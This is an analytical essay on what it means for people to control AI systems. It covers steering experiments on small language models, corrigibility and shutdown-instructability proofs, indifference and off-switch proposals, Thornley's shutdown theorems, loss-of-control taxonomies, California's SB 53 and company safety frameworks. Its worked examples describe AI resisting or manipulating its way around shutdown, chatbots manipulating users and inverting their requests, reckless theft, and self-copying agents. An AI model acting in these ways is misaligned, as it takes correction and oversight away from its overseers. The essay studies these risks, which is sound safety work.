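The guarantee is much weaker for rare outputs. If one input in a thousand leads to a certain bin, 104 samples have a 90% chance of missing it. Lowering *p* to 0.001 raises the requirement to 5,296 samples, and it keeps growing in proportion to 1/*p*, which is a serious obstacle for claims about rare failures. (For a toxicity score with eight bins and the same *p*, the formula gives 5,073. The paper prints 2,204, apparently because it mixes base-10 and natural logarithms.)

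The calculation establishes nothing about inputs chosen by an opponent. Suppose one prompt in ten billion produces a harmful answer. Random sampling will almost never find it, but someone who searches deliberately, as Bhargava and colleagues' program searched for its prompts, needs to find it only once. Cheng and colleagues say that their guarantees do not transfer to a different distribution of inputs, a different readout or different starting prompts. They also write that a target outside the estimated set is unreachable with probability at least 1 − δ. Given the theorem, "unreachable" can only mean that inputs like the sampled ones seldom reach the target.

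For controllability, the tester has to repeat the work from many starting prompts. A second bound puts their number at

*n* ≥ log(εδ′) / log(1 − α)

where ε limits the error in the estimated controllable set and δ′ is the part of the error budget that goes to the choice of starting prompts. With α = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and δ′ = 0.025, 64 starting prompts are enough. But the chances of error in the 64 reachable sets add up, so each set needs far more than 95% confidence. Allowing each an error of 0.04% keeps the overall confidence at 95% and raises *m* from 104 to 198. The whole test then takes about 12,700 conversations, which is affordable for a small model and a short task.

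### What the experiments found

Cheng and colleagues tested SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, three small language models whose names give their size in billions of adjustable numbers. In the formality test, a program sent the model a request for a given level of formality. After each miss, it sent back the requested and actual levels, for up to five turns. When the request came without examples, none of the models was fully controllable within five turns, and all leaned towards formal text. The table shows the results when the request included five worked examples. Each entry is the share of the wanted range that the model could reach from at least 90% of starting prompts.

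| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality from 0 to 1 | Not all | All | All |
| String of 1 to 10 characters | Under 80% | Under 80% | 80% |
| Average word length of 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| An even or an odd number | Not all | All | Not all |

Success on one task did not predict success on another. Qwen3-4B had full control of formality, but when asked for long words it tended to produce stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox. SmolLM3-3B usually produced an even or odd number as the program requested, but it still failed the test, because a good average can hide starting prompts from which the model cannot produce one of the two.

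Feedback often failed to bring the models closer to the target. In one conversation, the target formality was 96.31%, and Qwen3-4B's first answer scored 99.72%. After feedback that this was too formal, it wrote "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once", which scored 99.64%. It then changed the last words twice without getting closer and ended by repeating the sentence. Examples helped Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B more than feedback did, but feedback helped SmolLM3-3B more.

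The image models' results for calibration can differ widely from their results for the other two premises. Two of them, FLUX-s and SDXL, could produce the whole range of colour saturation, but the correlation between the saturation the program requested and the saturation it got was below 0.1, so a user could not choose the result. When asked for 0 to 20 objects on a white background, FLUX-s had a correlation above 0.9 between the requested and produced numbers, but it was still typically off by about three and a half objects.

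Cheng and colleagues confirmed by hand that some prompt could produce the extremes of formality, but the models failed with the program's fixed requests and feedback, which resemble what an ordinary user might type. Bhargava and colleagues, by contrast, let a program try strange strings that no user would think of. A customer cares about which outputs are reachable with ordinary requests, but anyone guarding against misuse also has to consider those reachable with strange strings.

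The controllable share of the formality range rose steadily with model size across versions of Qwen3 from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and the two other text tasks tested this way showed the same trend. Calibration improved less, and without examples even the largest version missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for texts of random formality. The strongest models of late 2026 are probably much easier to steer on such tasks, but the experiments did not include any comparable models.

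In the general form of a control claim, C is the maximum capability the system is assumed to have, and the law of requisite variety makes a more capable system harder to control. Steering instead requires a minimum capability, because a model that cannot count characters cannot be steered to produce a ten-character string. A company could therefore report with good evidence that its new model is more controllable than the last one because it is easier to steer, even though the same gain in ability makes other kinds of control harder.

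### Outputs that must stay out of reach

A model that people can steer anywhere is also one that they can steer to harm. Soatto and colleagues drew this conclusion from their own result: if chatbots are controllable, an adversary can bring them to any state, so designers must keep them away from the undesirable ones, much as a robot's route planner keeps it away from obstacles. Steering and safety make opposite demands on the inputs:

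- Steering: for every wanted output, *some* permitted input produces it.
- Safety: for *every* permitted input, the output is not a harmful one.

One successful prompt proves that an output is reachable, but an output may still be reachable even after any number of prompts have failed to produce it.

A system can meet both demands if the wanted outputs and the harmful ones do not overlap. In terms of the control claim, its reachable set should include everything the useful work W requires and nothing that counts as failure X. But wanted and harmful outputs often overlap. For example, an explanation of how a type of lock fails is useful to both a locksmith and a burglar, and a readout that measures only the text cannot be used to determine which of them asked for it.

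Whether a model is controllable also depends on whose inputs count. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways of steering models that include editing their internal numbers and intervening in their calculations as they run, as well as improving the prompt. A developer can do all of this, whereas most users can only type. The same model can therefore have a large reachable set for its developer and a smaller one for its users. A company may well want that, and would then count control by the developer as a success and control by users as a failure.

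*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that training can remove harmful outputs from the set users can reach. It proves that, with the layer design common in current language models, almost any outcome of training leaves every output with some input that produces it. The theorem applies to inputs in the form of the continuous numbers a model computes with, which ordinary users cannot set directly, and it does not carry over to typed prompts. It also does not show that anyone can find the input for a given output. Someone who must specify a harmful text in full to obtain it already has it, but a robot can still do harm by carrying out movements that its user specified in full.

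Jiang and Haghtalab conclude that safety training is not a sufficient defence on its own, which seems right even with these limits. A filter on the answers can make the reachable set of the whole product smaller than that of the model inside it. A claim that an output is unreachable should therefore be about the product with its safeguards, including D and G, because the claim may well be false of the model alone.

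### Systems that act between instructions

In all these experiments, the model produces one output per prompt and then stops until the next prompt. Bhargava and colleagues left chatbots and models with tools to future work. Cheng and colleagues allow five turns, but a person, or a program in their place, can still intervene at every turn, and the readout measures only the latest output. An agent may take hundreds of actions on one instruction, and the effects of those actions accumulate.

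Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, therefore define failure by the state of the world instead of the text. One of their examples is a shopping assistant that must keep its user's bank balance above the monthly cost of living. They write ℓ(*s*) for the distance between the present state *s* and failure, so that a negative value means that failure has happened. The value of a situation is the closest the agent comes to failure if it does its best from then on:

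V = max over ways of acting ( min over time ℓ(*s*ₜ) )

Suppose the balance is $2,600, the limit is $2,000 and no income is due. The agent confirms an order that commits the user to four non-refundable payments of $200. The confirmation message is unobjectionable, and after the first payment the balance is still $400 above the limit. But V is −$200 as soon as the order is confirmed, because the fourth payment will take the balance to $1,800 whatever the agent does next. Testing each message, or each day's balance, would reveal the problem too late.

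Blocking an AI system's outputs may not prevent harm. If an agent is driving a car towards an obstacle at high speed, refusing to act can cause a crash. In simulated driving and online shopping, safeguards that Pandya and colleagues trained on outcomes recognised danger more reliably than ones trained on text, with no loss of useful work. The designers could define failure exactly in those simulations, but this is much harder for an agent with access to a company's email account.

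The earlier *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) includes the user in the control problem. Its safe set contains the situations from which the AI system can avoid failure, whatever the people involved do within stated limits. For example, if a chatbot tells a child to put a bowl in the microwave, a safe answer must specify the kind of bowl, because the child might pick a metal one. In *GenCtrl* the user steers the model, whereas here the AI system steers and the user's behaviour is the disturbance.

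People then exercise control mainly beforehand, by deciding what counts as failure and which human behaviour the system must be prepared for. If the designers prepare it for everything a person could do, it becomes too cautious to be very useful. If they plan for a narrower range of behaviour, it can do more, but the guarantee no longer covers reckless users.

Even this version assumes that the people's objective stays in place. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) ranks systems on five levels by how much of the control arrangement an AI agent can change while running. At the lowest level the rules are fixed, and at the highest the agent creates new arrangements and objectives as it runs. Once an agent can replace the target, proof that the original target was reachable no longer shows that the agent will pursue it.

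The steering standard thus assumes a system that responds to inputs, lets people choose the target and does little between inputs. A chatbot fits this fairly well. A coding agent fits it less well, because an engineer may give it a task in the morning and not read the result until evening. If the agent misunderstands the task early on, a better instruction the next day comes too late, so the engineer needs a way to interrupt it.

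## Control as being able to stop and correct a system

Under this standard, people control a system if they can stop it, correct it and restart it whenever they choose. They do not need to predict what the system will do, or be able to steer it to every output they want, as long as stopping it in time prevents the harm.

In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the term "corrigible" for a system that cooperates with such correction. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, quote their four criteria. In short, a corrigible system must:

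- tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- not attempt to manipulate or deceive them;
- tend to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least tell the programmers;
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

Being able to stop and correct a system takes much more than a working off switch, because a system with a goal will usually achieve more of it by continuing to run. As Russell wrote in *Human Compatible*, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Such a system might avoid shutdown without ever touching the switch, by misleading people about what it is doing.

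### Three conditions for a safe stop

Carey and Everitt turn part of this list into mathematics. They consider a single request to shut down and describe it as a chain of causes:

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

D₁ is what the system does before the person decides anything. H is the person's request, with H = 0 for "shut down". D₂ is the system's decision about whether to comply, and S is what happens, with S = 0 if the system and any agents it has created stop. D₂ and S are separate because a system may decide to stop but fail to do so, for instance if an agent it created earlier keeps working. U is the benefit to the person, with zero as a neutral result.

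Carey and Everitt call a system shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions. One is obedience:

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

The expression do(H = 0) means that someone sets the request from outside, regardless of what would normally cause it. The system must therefore stop even if the request comes in circumstances where this person would never ordinarily make one.

The system must also ensure vigilance. A person is vigilant if they request shutdown whenever they would expect a better result from stopping the system than from letting it continue, given what they can observe. Someone who requests shutdown too often still counts as vigilant. The system must act so that the person is vigilant with probability one, which rules out hiding a problem from them.

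The remaining condition is caution:

E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0

Shutting the system down must, on average, leave the person no worse off than the neutral level. Otherwise, a system could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. For example, an agent that has rebuilt a company's payroll in a way that nobody else understands can be perfectly obedient and still never be asked to stop.

Together these conditions guarantee that the expected benefit, E[U], is not negative. We can see this by sorting the situations the person might face by what they can observe. In situations where going on would be worse than stopping, a vigilant person requests shutdown and an obedient system shuts down, so the person gets what stopping brings. In all the others, going on is at least as good as stopping, and a person who requests shutdown anyway still gets what stopping brings. So in every situation the person can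 expect at least as much as they would from stopping. Averaged over all situations, E[U] is at least E[U_{S=0}], and caution makes that at least zero.

The proof uses only the system's behaviour and its effects, so it applies whether or not the system plans towards a goal. Soares and colleagues' criteria partly concern what a system attempts, which is harder to test from outside. But looking only at behaviour can allow some manipulation. A system that cured cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power would still be shutdown instructable if the cure outweighed the manipulation.

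### A chatbot that does what people want and disobeys them

Carey and Everitt's running example is a very capable chatbot whose training rewards it for keeping people talking. Suppose the conversation is worth +1 to half its users and −1 to the other half, and ending it is worth 0. The chatbot's policy could be to respect users' judgement and obey them, or to manipulate every user into making the wrong request and then do the opposite of what they ask.

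| Policy | User who gains from talking | User who loses by talking | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect and obey | Does not ask to stop; the chat goes on (+1) | Asks to stop; the chat ends (0) | ½ |
| Manipulate and invert | Asks to stop; the chat goes on (+1) | Does not ask to stop; the chat ends (0) | ½ |

Both policies give every user the better result. The manipulative one is even shutdown aligned, Carey and Everitt's term for a system that stops whenever stopping is better, whether or not anyone asks it to. Shutdown alignment and caution together also guarantee a non-negative expected benefit, without anyone having to supervise the system all the time.

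The policies lead to different results if the users' values change. Suppose the users now care only about the chatbot doing as they say. The manipulative chatbot disobeys all of them, so its average benefit falls to −1, whereas shutting down would have given 0. Carey and Everitt call such a policy obstructive. A non-obstructive system does at least as well as shutting down would, even after people change what they value and behave accordingly. The researcher Alex Turner proposed non-obstruction in 2020 as the underlying reason for wanting corrigible systems.

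Carey and Everitt prove that a system is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change of values and behaviour that leaves people's vigilance intact. Shutdown alignment gives no such guarantee. The result sharpens the earlier dispute about whether perfect alignment would bring control. A system can match what people want today, and so bring them all the benefit they could ask for, without leaving them able to change their minds. (Non-obstruction does not require caution, so an indispensable system can pass the test.)

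In some circumstances the two properties nearly coincide. Suppose a cautious system can reliably bring about its own shutdown, does not shut down every time, and is never sure enough of a person's values to rule out that the person would be better off without it. Then it can be shutdown aligned only by leaving the person able to judge and obeying the requests they actually make. This depends on the system's uncertainty, because a chatbot that can work out what each user wants does not need to obey their requests to be shutdown aligned.

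### Removing the reason to resist

Besides a definition of control, engineers need a method for building a system that meets it. Several older proposals try to provide such a method by changing the system's goals so that it gains nothing by resisting shutdown or correction.

Under utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, the system gets a compensating reward if people ask it to stop. Suppose a system expects a reward of 10 from finishing its task and 2 from shutting down on request, so it gains 8 by preventing the request. If the designers add 8 to its reward whenever the request comes, it has no reason either to prevent the request or to provoke it.

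The indifferent agent plans as though the shutdown request would never come, so it has no reason to maintain a switch that is useful only during shutdown, to keep people properly informed, or to avoid creating other agents that will not stop. In one of Carey and Everitt's counterexamples, manipulating a person raises the agent's reward, and some manipulated people don't request a shutdown when they need one. The indifferent agent manipulates the person and then obeys every request it gets. The average benefit to the person is −¼, which is worse than shutting down.

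Jessica Taylor's 2016 variant, causal indifference, makes the agent plan both for receiving the request to stop and for not receiving it, while ignoring its own influence on whether the request comes. This agent prepares to stop and avoids creating agents that would carry on. But it still has no reason to keep people informed, and it manipulates the person in the same counterexample.

Interruptibility, which Orseau and Armstrong introduced in 2016, applies the idea to systems that learn from experience. If staff often switch off a warehouse robot near the loading dock, and its learning counts the reward it lost there, the robot may learn to avoid the dock or the staff. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) describes the key as treating people's interventions as internal to the agent rather than to its environment. This can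 keep the robot from learning to dodge interruptions, but, like utility indifference, it gives the robot no reason to keep the switch working or to tell staff when they should use it.

### The off-switch game

In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described an off-switch game in which a robot tries to do whatever benefits a person but does not know exactly what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the person its plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

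Suppose the planned action is worth +10 to the person with probability *q* and −10 otherwise, and switching the system off is worth 0. The person knows which value the action has but wrongly allows or stops it with probability *e*. On average, acting at once is worth 20*q* − 10, and waiting for the person to decide is worth 10*q* − 10*e*.

| Robot's confidence *q* | Act at once | Switch off | Wait, if the person never errs | Wait, if the person errs 1 time in 10 |
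|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 0 | **6** | **5** |
| 95% | **9** | 0 | **9.5** | 8.5 |

If the person never errs, the robot does best to wait, because the person stops it exactly when the action is bad. The game is attractive because the robot leaves the switch alone to achieve its own aim. But if the person errs one time in ten, a robot that is 95% confident in its plan does better to act without asking. In this example, waiting beats acting only if the person's error rate, *e*, is lower than the robot's doubt about its plan, 1 − *q*.

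A robot that stops deferring to people when it is sure of itself is behaving sensibly if its confidence is justified. But people most need an off switch when a system is both sure of itself and wrong. Carey and Everitt cite results in which such systems ignore instructions, either because the person is not fully rational or because the system started with inaccurate beliefs.

Their own counterexample concerns an operator with one of three preferences. The agent can manipulate the operator to shift the reported preference by one place, then shift it back, which earns it slightly more than plain obedience. If the agent is wrong about how manipulation affects this operator, the average benefit falls to −⅔. An agent that obeys without manipulating the operator gets +⅔ either way.

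The robot in the game also cannot tamper with the switch. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) studies a related game in which the system can block or cause its own shutdown. Those two actions are central to what philosophers call the shutdown problem.

### Thornley's theorems

The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. This is easy for DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, which has no information about a button and no way to reach one. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems about agents that have both information about the button and a way to reach it.

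One theorem links an agent's preferences to how it tampers with its shutdown button. Suppose people will press the button with probability 50% if the agent leaves it alone, 10% if the agent tries to prevent the pressing and 90% if it tries to cause it. An agent that prefers the results of staying on will reliably try to prevent the pressing, and one that prefers the results of shutting down will reliably try to cause it. The theorem has six conditions, most of which sound harmless. For example, the agent must think at least one step ahead and want a better chance of getting whatever it prefers. It must also care about tampering only for what it leads to.

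An agent would leave the button alone if it had no preference about whether it was pressed, but another of the theorems shows that this is rare when the agent's preferences are complete. Completeness means that if the agent prefers neither of two options, they are exactly tied, so the slightest improvement to either one breaks the tie. In Thornley's example, an agent can collect from zero to five facts in a short run or a long run, and it prefers more facts when the runs are the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. Each short run can tie with at most one long run, so at most six pairs are tied, and the agent prefers one length to the other in at least 30.

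The last theorem is that the more patient an agent is, the more it would give up to control whether its shutdown button is pressed. Suppose the fact-finder would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and regards a day without facts as no better or worse than being off. It would then give up today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown tomorrow. Patience is a large part of what makes an agent useful, because a useful agent must sometimes accept less now to get more later.

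An agent that leaves the shutdown button alone must therefore violate at least one of the conditions. The obvious option is to train it to dislike tampering with the button, but Thornley objects that nobody can currently check whether this dislike covers methods that never came up in training or would survive an unusually large temptation. Making the agent impatient would make it safer but less useful. The remaining option is to give it incomplete preferences.

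### Agents with incomplete preferences

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length (POST). Preference is defined here by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. People often have incomplete preferences. A customer may choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. In training, the agent gets less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length. It cannot observe or remember its earlier choices, so it does best by choosing the length at random.

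An agent without preferences between lengths of run need not choose at random whether to resist shutdown. A competent agent never treats any length as strictly impossible, because if it did, no later evidence could change its mind. Every option it faces in the real world, including resistance, therefore leaves every length possible. Thornley argues that an agent without preferences between lengths will not give up anything to make one length more likely than another.

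One example is a deliberately misaligned agent that cares only about paperclips. If it resists shutdown, it loses one paperclip but is much more likely to run for longer.

| Choice | Paperclips in the shorter run | Paperclips in the longer run | Chance of the longer run | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists. A POST-agent compares the choices separately for each length, and allowing shutdown wins both times, by 1 to 0 and by 3 to 2. If neither choice wins at every length, the agent adds up the utilities without weighting them by probability. Writing *u*ₗ(X) for the utility of option X in a run of length *l*,

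ordinary agent: maximise Σₗ P(*l* | X) *u*ₗ(X)

POST-agent: maximise Σₗ *u*ₗ(X)

Such an agent behaves like a person who is certain that nothing they do can change their chance of dying at any moment, but who may still save for old age. An agent under utility indifference, by contrast, acts as if it were certain to stay on, so it would invest for years ahead even if people were about to stop it.

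The argument works only if resisting shutdown sets the agent back in some way. Thornley thinks it nearly always does, since resisting takes time and computing power that the agent could have used to pursue its goal. In one exception, the agent builds its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button only because that is the most convenient site. Thornley proposes having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by accident.

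The proposal also makes agents reckless. Suppose that an agent can earn its user $1 legally or steal $2, and will earn another $100 if it is still running afterwards. It has a 99% chance of being shut down before then if it steals, and a 1% chance if it works legally. An ordinary agent expects $100 from working and $3 from stealing, so it works. The POST-agent steals, because stealing yields more both if it is shut down ($2 rather than $1) and if it keeps running ($102 rather than $101). Thornley replies that people can shut this agent down and retrain it to care about the law, whereas they get no second attempt with an agent that resists shutdown. This reply works for petty theft, but not if the first reckless act does irreversible damage.

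### Tests and objections

The experiments so far are small. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes work in which Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins on a grid, where reaching a certain square delays the end of the game. They scored neutrality by

−Σₗ P(*l*) log₂ P(*l*)

which is highest if the agent makes every length of game equally likely. They scored usefulness by the share of coins the agent collected out of those it could have collected in a game of that length. The agents came close to the maximum on both.

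Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness misses a large loss. Suppose that the short game offers one coin and the long game 1,000. A perfectly neutral agent plays the short game half the time, so it averages about 500 coins and still gets a perfect usefulness score, while an ordinary agent gets 1,000 coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the everyday meaning of usefulness. According to Thornley, the agent would not choose lengths at random in the real world, but it would still refuse to give up anything for a longer run, however much good it could do with the extra time.

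Thorstad also objects to the theorem about tampering with the button. A dog that wants to eat something disgusting may still drop it on command, because the command changes what the dog prefers. Similarly, a request to shut down gives an agent new evidence that people expect harm if it goes on, and an agent that cares about their wishes will not be indifferent to tampering after such a request. The theorem therefore supports fears of catastrophe only if we also assume that agents will be badly mistaken about people's wishes or largely unconcerned with them. Thorstad thinks nobody has yet defended this assumption adequately.

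That reading of the theorem seems right. But Thorstad's solution works only for agents that care what people want, so it cannot support a control claim in the narrow sense, which must hold whatever the system tends to do.

### What the results assume about the system and the person

Utility indifference, the off-switch game and Thornley's theorems all describe an agent that compares actions by how well their expected results serve a stable goal. Today's models may or may not have such goals. The problem they address also arises only if the agent is capable enough to understand the switch and affect its use, and an ordinary off switch is enough for a less capable agent.

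Greater capability does not always weaken these results. Thornley's proof for POST-agents assumes the agent is competent enough that it never treats any length of run as impossible and never gives anything up for a change that makes no difference to it. A less competent agent might violate these conditions and resist shutdown for no good reason. The general form of a control claim would then need a lower limit on C as well as an upper one.

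Shutdown instructability assumes nothing about a system's goals or planning, but it needs a person who knows when to stop the system. Evidence on how well people supervise automation suggests that this is difficult. A person can always be vigilant by requesting shutdown every time, but then the system does none of the useful work W. Carey and Everitt offer an algorithm that lets a system maximise any reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution. They point out that vigilance and caution depend on what truly benefits the person, and that anyone who could calculate that would have much less need to give the system instructions.

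Even if a system obeys a command to shut down, someone has to define what counts as shutting down. Cutting the power is enough for a simple program, but it may be dangerous for a system that runs an electricity network, and useless if the system has already passed its work to other agents. Carey and Everitt suggest that a system should ideally stop influencing the world and hand control back responsibly, which takes more ability than switching off.

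People can test obedience only in some settings and must then rely on it in others. Gunter and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a system that does not resist shutdown in one setting will not resist it in a slightly different one. If every policy within ε of the best possible score shuts down in fewer than *N* steps on average, then in a sufficiently similar setting, every policy within ε/2 of the best possible score shuts down in fewer than *N* + 1 steps on average. The guarantee fails if the new setting contains a state that closely resembles shutdown but from which the system can return. For language models, they assume no reward function and limit how fast the probability of shutting down can fall as the inputs change. Their notion of safety is weaker than shutdown instructability because it allows a system to resist for a while as long as it shuts down later.

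Real systems fall short of perfect obedience: Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, found that seven recent models mostly obeyed shutdown requests, but that none did so in every scenario. An imperfect system can still be worth running if its failures are rare and their cost is limited. Let *r* be the probability that the system needs stopping and does not stop, whether because the person missed the problem or because the system disobeyed, and let *L* be the most that such a lapse can cost compared with stopping. The earlier proof then gives

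E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}] − *rL*

If *r* is 1 in 10,000 and *L* is $10 million, lapses cost at most $1,000 on average, which a company might well accept. If *L* has no upper limit, neither does the average loss, unless *r* is zero. Carey and Everitt's theorem on non-obstruction requires certainty because it covers every change in people's values, including changes that make a single lapse arbitrarily harmful.

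## Control as keeping the chance of serious harm below a limit

Under the standard that companies and lawmakers use most for the strongest AI models, people are in control if the probability of certain unacceptable outcomes stays below a limit. In a control claim, this standard sets the failure X and the tolerated probability p, but not the method. A company may restrict the system, monitor it, or rely on it being too weak to cause those outcomes.

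In 2023, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of company policies built on this standard. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such a policy. The policies aim to keep risk at an acceptable level, which leaves open which outcomes count and what probability of them is too high.

### Degrees of loss of control

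Official definitions differ on how serious a failure must be to count as loss of control. The EU's Code of Practice refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Read literally, that covers a coding agent that ignores one instruction. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review, includes only cases with "no clear path to regaining control".

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, place events on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects, and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means stopping both the system and any process it has set off. For example, if a system helped start an epidemic, the epidemic could continue after people switched the system off.

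They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate their economic cost. From these they derived three degrees of loss of control.

| Degree | Harm | Range | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited and easy to contain | Below about $1.4 billion | An agent deletes a database after an instruction to change nothing |
| Bounded loss of control | Great, and hard but possible to contain | From $1.4 billion up to existential catastrophe | A system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and recovery is slow |
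| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent | Existential catastrophe | Human extinction |

Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded loss of control and four were strict. The least expensive would cost about $30 billion, so Stix and colleagues conclude that deviations should not count as loss of control. They took their lower boundary from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted it for inflation. The same assessment used $100 million for earthquakes, floods and attacks on physical infrastructure, so another defensible choice would have set the boundary at a tenth of the level.

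A bigger weakness of the dollar scale is that Stix and colleagues use the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so the two axes in effect become one. Suppose an agent copies itself onto thousands of machines, uses a little electricity and does nothing else, and nobody can remove it. This counts as a deviation by cost, although people can neither direct the agent nor stop it. It fits none of the three degrees by their verbal definitions. Stix and colleagues also leave out gradual disempowerment because they found its outcome too uncertain.

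Barrett and colleagues describe two views of losing control of an AI system. On one view, it is a harm in itself. On the more common view, it is a hazardous state that may or may not lead to harm. If a company limits the chance of entering that state, people can discover a failure before anyone is hurt. If it limits only the chance of the resulting harm, it may meet its limit for years with a system that nobody could have stopped, because the system never did anything terrible.

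### California's definition

The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, mostly takes the second view. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

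- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition therefore covers escape from control only as a way of causing large-scale harm. Under the law, a risk that a model will escape without hurting anyone is not catastrophic. A risk of a thousand separate incidents that cost $2 million each is not catastrophic either, although together they would cost $2 billion.

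The law sets a lower bar for the critical safety incidents that developers must report, normally within 15 days. Loss of control qualifies if it causes one death or bodily injury. The law also covers a hazardous state before any harm follows. A model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring can qualify if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

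SB 53 describes the required probability only as "foreseeable and material", which does not settle whether a yearly chance of one in a hundred, or one in a million, is tolerable. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must instead define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, publish them in a framework and comply with it. Under § 22757.15 of the California Business and Professions Code (2025), a company that breaks its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A California Assembly analysis describes the approach as "very light-touch" and centred on transparency.

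### Where the numbers are

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet both California's law and the EU's Code, uses nearly the same threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion. For loss of control, it sorts models into three tiers by what they can do. A model in the middle tier, for instance, can hide flaws in software well enough to get past expert review. OpenAI says it estimates the probability of harm, but its rules for accepting risk set no maximum probability. It decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by making a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

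Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for much worse outcomes, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their systems will not cause such outcomes, but does not specify how small the remaining chance must be. It does include numerical thresholds for capability, such as a doubling of the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to AI doing the research.

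xAI (2025), the developer of the chatbot Grok, did adopt two numerical limits for releasing a model. It had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. Both numbers limit test scores. Neither limits the chance that anyone comes to harm, and a model that lies in 49% of such cases would pass. The newsletter ailabwatch, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, objected that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". The rules for accepting risk in the next version, by xAI (2026), contain neither number. They refer to safety margins and an overall judgement, and the company says that the probabilities of particular loss-of-control scenarios are difficult to predict.

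These rules thus put numbers on the size of the harm, the capability of the model or its test scores, but not on the probability of the harm. Company policies came before the laws, and GovAI, a research institute for AI governance, notes in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU. It is therefore unsurprising that California leaves the question of probability to the companies.

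### Proof

The number is missing partly because nobody knows how to show that a frontier system meets it. The strongest evidence would be a mathematical proof. Engineers can sometimes prove things about the software around a model, for example that an isolated machine has no permitted route to the live service. Such a proof does not cover what the agent will do inside that machine or what effects its approved work will have outside it.

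Casper and Mindermann discuss methods that would put quantitative bounds on an AI system's behaviour, as engineers do for jet engines and nuclear reactors. They find that these methods are neither common nor practical for frontier systems, and cannot give strong assurances with current models. Judging by the research they call for, engineers would need verifiable models of how an AI system affects its surroundings, ways to turn what a model has learned into ordinary code, or ways to build large systems from small verified parts. Engineers would also need an exact definition of harm, which is hard to give outside a simulation.

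### What a clean test record establishes

In a less demanding, statistical approach, testers run the system many times, count the failures and calculate how high the true failure rate could still be. The simplest case is a test with no failures.

Suppose the system fails with probability *q* each time. The chance that *n* independent trials all come out clean is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *q* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

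(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *q* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 clean trials, the bound is 1 in 1,000, so a million uses could still produce about 1,000 failures. The true rate may well be zero, but 3,000 clean trials cannot rule out a rate slightly below 1 in 1,000. One failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound to nearly 1,600 in a million.

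A coding agent that proposes 200 changes a day completes 3,000 trials in 15 working days. The earlier control claim for that agent would have required about 150 million trials, which would take 3,000 years at the same pace. Testers can run many copies of the agent at once, but they still need 150 million realistic tasks and a reliable way to check every result.

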